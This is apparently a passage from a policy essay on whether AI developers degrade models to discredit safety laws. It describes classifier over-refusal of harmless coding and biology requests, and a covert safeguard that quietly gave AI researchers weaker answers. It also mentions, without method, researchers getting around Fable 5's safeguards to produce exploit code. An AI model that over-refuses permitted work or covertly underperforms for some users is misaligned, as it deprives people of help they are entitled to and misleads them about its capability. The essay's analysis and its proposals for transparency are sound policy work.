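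Yew and Judge describe how these methods can benefit a company. They do not claim that the methods fail to protect people, or show why the company adopted them. Amodei may have been right that the tests were immature. Yew and Judge's argument still gives a reason to expect little deliberate over-refusal. A developer that wants regulators to trust its voluntary safeguards needs them to appear to work well, and a chatbot that refuses to edit harmless code makes them look bad.

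### Two models of firms under a safety rule

Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of how firms respond to safety rules. In Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, two companies build a product in turn. A creator trains a general-purpose model and gives it a level of safety β₀. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use, such as medicine, and raises its safety to β₁. Customers pay r for each unit of final safety, and the creator receives a share δ of the revenue. In the simplest version, the profits are:

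Creator: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The terms c₀ and c₁ reflect how expensive safety is for each company. Without regulation, the creator invests until β₀ = δr/2c₀, and the specialist adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁. In an invented example where r is 2, both cost terms are 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, each adds 0.5 units of safety, giving the finished product a safety level of 1.

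Now suppose a law requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.9, slightly less than the market already delivers. The creator can then stop investing in safety. The specialist has to supply all 0.9 units itself or leave the market, and it stays because it still makes a small profit. Final safety falls from 1 to 0.9.

| | No rule | Specialist must reach 0.9 | Creator must reach 0.55 and specialist 1.1 |
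|---|---|---|---|
| Safety from the creator | 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Safety of the finished product | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Creator's profit | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

The last column illustrates Laufer and colleagues' other main result. Each company would gain if both invested more, but neither can rely on the other to do so. A law that binds both removes that doubt, so safety and both companies' profits rise.

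The example fixes the companies' shares, but Laufer and colleagues also let the companies bargain over the split before they invest. The researchers find that a weak rule on specialists alone can backfire in a wide range of cases, if the creator would otherwise have spent something on safety and the specialist would have made a profit. In one of their examples, a creator supplies three specialists, and a rule on the specialists alone makes two of the three products less safe.

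The economic model assumes that customers pay for safety, that the regulator can measure it, and that penalties are strict enough to ensure compliance. The frontier laws differ from the case in which regulation backfires because they bind the creators of the underlying AI model and set no minimum level of safety. The result is more relevant to a law that regulates only the makers of medical chatbots and not the creators of the AI model they use. Even then, the law would make the product less safe, whereas over-refusal usually comes from too much caution.

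*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) uses a computer simulation to test whether a clearer rule is easier to exploit, comparing a vague rule with one precise enough for a computer to check. Eighty simulated firms choose among seven strategies, from exceeding the rule to openly breaking it. They learn by trial and error which strategies earn the most, and they copy successful competitors.

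The share of firms that end up just inside the legal limit rises from 36.7 per cent under the vague rule to 41.1 per cent under the precise rule, and the index of harm to consumers rises from 0.175 to 0.202. Letting the regulator adjust the rule as harm appears lowers the index only to 0.194. A design with partly random audits and a separate check on actual harm lowers it to 0.177 without increasing the total number of audits. Most firms still use strategies close to the limit, but these strategies do less damage.

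All the costs and payoffs in the simulation are invented, and strategies near the limit are cheaper and more harmful by assumption. The simulation therefore shows that learning and imitation can make firms gather at a legal limit, but not how often real firms do so. Developers facing the 10 per cent limit on harmful answers imagined earlier would likewise learn the cheapest way to stay just inside it.

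In neither model can a firm gain by degrading its product to turn people against the rule. Companies in Laufer and colleagues' model cannot change the law. The regulator in He's model can change its rule, but it responds to measured harm and to firms clustering at the limit, not to angry customers or voters. Firms in either model may let quality fall to save money, so the models describe cost-driven degradation but do not show whether strategic degradation would work.

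### The blocking of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 American users lost access to a frontier model because of a government order, not a developer's choice about how to obey a safety law. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners for defensive security work, but it had much stronger safeguards.

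Amazon researchers found a way around those safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom he spoke to that day, 11 June.

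The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened the next morning. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, while a source at Anthropic says the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Sacks alleged that Amodei had called the weakness minor and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A senior official told Politico that the order was a "last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

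Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, inside or outside the United States, but did not tell Anthropic to shut them down. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had to disable both models for everyone to comply. Willison (2026), who ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

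| Restriction | Who decided on it |
|---|---|
| Foreign nationals need a licence to use the models | Commerce Department |
| No customer can use them | Anthropic, to comply with that order |
| More coding requests go to an older model after Fable 5's return | Anthropic, after talks with the government |
| Fable 5 answers almost no biology questions at launch | Anthropic |

Anthropic therefore did more than the order required, but it had a good reason. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check the nationality of its users, who by its own count numbered in the hundreds of millions. This only partly explains its handling of Mythos 5, since Anthropic knew which organisations were using that model. But those organisations presumably employed foreigners too, and a mistake could have led to criminal penalties. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that the letter required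 a licence even for "domestic transfer" of the models, so Anthropic could not be sure that it was legal to serve an American company.

It is unclear whether the order was lawful. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it rested on powers never designed for AI systems that the public uses online, and that it might conflict with free speech law. Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic objected more narrowly, writing that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute, but that this order did not meet that standard.

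The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It conceded that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If Anthropic's tests were sound, users got a worse product for very little extra safety, because an attacker could have used another model. The government may have seen evidence that Anthropic did not publish.

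None of this looks like strategic degradation. Anthropic lost sales while it was preparing to go public, sent technical staff to Washington within two days and restored the model as soon as it could. It did tell users that the government was responsible, as Apple did with Siri AI. But Apple could have launched its assistant by giving rivals the same access, whereas Anthropic had received an order that afternoon and could not continue as before without breaking it.

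### Whom users blamed

Many users who commented online blamed the government. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* found Reddit users who called the directive short-sighted and impossible to carry out. Others suspected, without evidence, that an OpenAI executive had asked for a favour. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI company, suggested that a short ban might increase demand for the model. The government's supporters blamed Anthropic for refusing to fix the weakness. These commenters follow AI closely, so their views don't show what the wider public thought.

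Anthropic made it easy for users to blame the government. The error message that Willison's script received linked to the company's statement about the order, where users could read who had issued the order, when and on what grounds. Most people learn less than that when a chatbot refuses a request.

After Fable 5 came back, it was harder to tell who was responsible for its restrictions. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users were complaining that the model had become worse, blocking basic biology questions and restricting programming more. The new classifier explains at least some of the trouble with programming. But Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, before the government intervened. Some of these users may have blamed the deal with the government for a restriction they hadn't noticed in the three days before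 the shutdown. Others complained about new limits on how much they could use the model, which were a matter of price. Such confusion would make it easy for a developer to hide an unpopular business decision behind a safety rule, though nothing suggests that Anthropic planned this.

### The nearest case of deliberate degradation

None of these accounts of Fable 5 describes a developer making a model worse to discredit a safety law. The nearest case is the safeguard that gave weaker answers to people working on advanced AI without telling them. Anthropic had disclosed it in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and expected it to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Critics found the paragraph within hours of the launch, and Anthropic had apologised by the next day.

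Goldman does not connect the safeguard with any law, and Anthropic did not claim that a law required it, but the case is still evidence about blame. Users quickly blamed the developer, even though the restriction affected very few of them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the restriction strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype that companies use to justify monopolies. So a developer can unintentionally damage both public support for safety measures and its own reputation. A company that did this on purpose would risk the same damage to its reputation and would also have to explain its motive.

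Secrecy also limits what outsiders can conclude from the lack of a documented case. Anthropic's critics knew about the safeguard because the company had described it in its own report. A developer that tightened an ordinary filter for political reasons would not publish a description for critics to find.

### Comparing a model across borders

One test is to ask the same model the same harmless questions from places with different laws. Suppose a researcher sends 2,000 questions from an account in a country with a strict safety law and the same 2,000 from an account in a country without one. The model refuses 90 (4.5 per cent) in the first country and 60 (3 per cent) in the second. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 80 tries, so the model probably behaves differently in the two places. The researcher could then ask the developer which part of the law requires the extra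 refusals.

The gap would not prove a political motive, because the developer might have read the law cautiously or be following another local rule, such as one on medical advice. The researcher would also have to use the same language, model version and settings in both places, and check whether the developer had sent some of the questions to a weaker model.

Finding no gap would also be hard to interpret, because a developer may find it cheaper to use its strictest filter everywhere. This is likely within the United States, where the state laws already work as a national standard. Researchers could instead test a model repeatedly before and after a law takes effect and compare it with rival models under the same law. If one developer's refusals jump on the day the law takes effect and its competitors' do not, the law alone probably does not explain the jump.

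### Reporting false refusals

Legislators could require developers to publish how often their models refuse harmless requests, alongside how often they catch harmful ones. Developers already measure both. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's instructions to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. No law had changed, which suggests that many of the earlier refusals came from an unfinished filter. Anthropic says it knowingly accepted them because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

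The 85 per cent figure comes from the company's own testing, and legislators could ask independent auditors to check such figures. The Illinois audits would be an obvious place to do this, though under the law they are not set up to examine false refusals.

A single average would not be enough. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 in two ways. The overall score was 75.14 per cent when an older model answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 74.92 per cent when each refusal counted as a failure. But on graduate-level science questions, where Fable 5 had scored 93.18 per cent with the older model's help, its score fell steeply when refusals counted as failures. A developer could publish the overall figure and hide that its model was nearly useless to scientists. Reports should give results by subject, and count a switch to a weaker model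 separately from both an answer and a refusal.

A simulation by He gives some support to checking outcomes as well as compliance. Removing the check on actual harm from his best design raised the harm index from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random element from the audits raised it only to 0.179. A regulator of chatbots could treat lost usefulness as one of the harms it checks. A legal maximum for false refusals would be risky, however, because a developer close to the maximum could comply by answering more dangerous questions. Publishing false refusal rates puts pressure on the developer without forcing that choice.

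### Giving the reason for a refusal

Developers could also tell users why a model refused. Anthropic notifies Fable 5 users when it blocks a request and passes it to Opus 4.8. A more informative notice would give the reason, whether a government order, a duty in a named law or the company's own policy, and a way to report a mistake. If a developer wrongly blamed a law, the regulator could see the claim and correct it.

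The notice need not help attackers, because a message such as "Our policy on biology blocked this request" reveals much less than the words that triggered the filter. The notice is harder to word when the company writes a safety framework and the law then makes it binding. "California law requires this refusal" would mislead users, because the company could have made a different promise. The company could make that clear by writing, "We promised this safeguard in our safety framework, and California law requires us to keep to it."

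An agreed scale for how serious a weakness is would help with disputes like the one in June. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each method of bypassing safeguards on how much the method adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same. Once agreed, the scale would make it harder for a government to justify blocking a whole model over a small flaw, or for a developer to justify a sweeping filter. But the companies drafting the scale would be among those assessed with it, the kind of arrangement Yew and Judge warn about.

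None of these measures would directly reveal a company's motive. Employees are most likely to know it, and SB 53 protects those who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law. Unless legislators extended that protection, it would probably not cover an employee who disclosed a lawful plan to irritate users until they opposed a safety rule.
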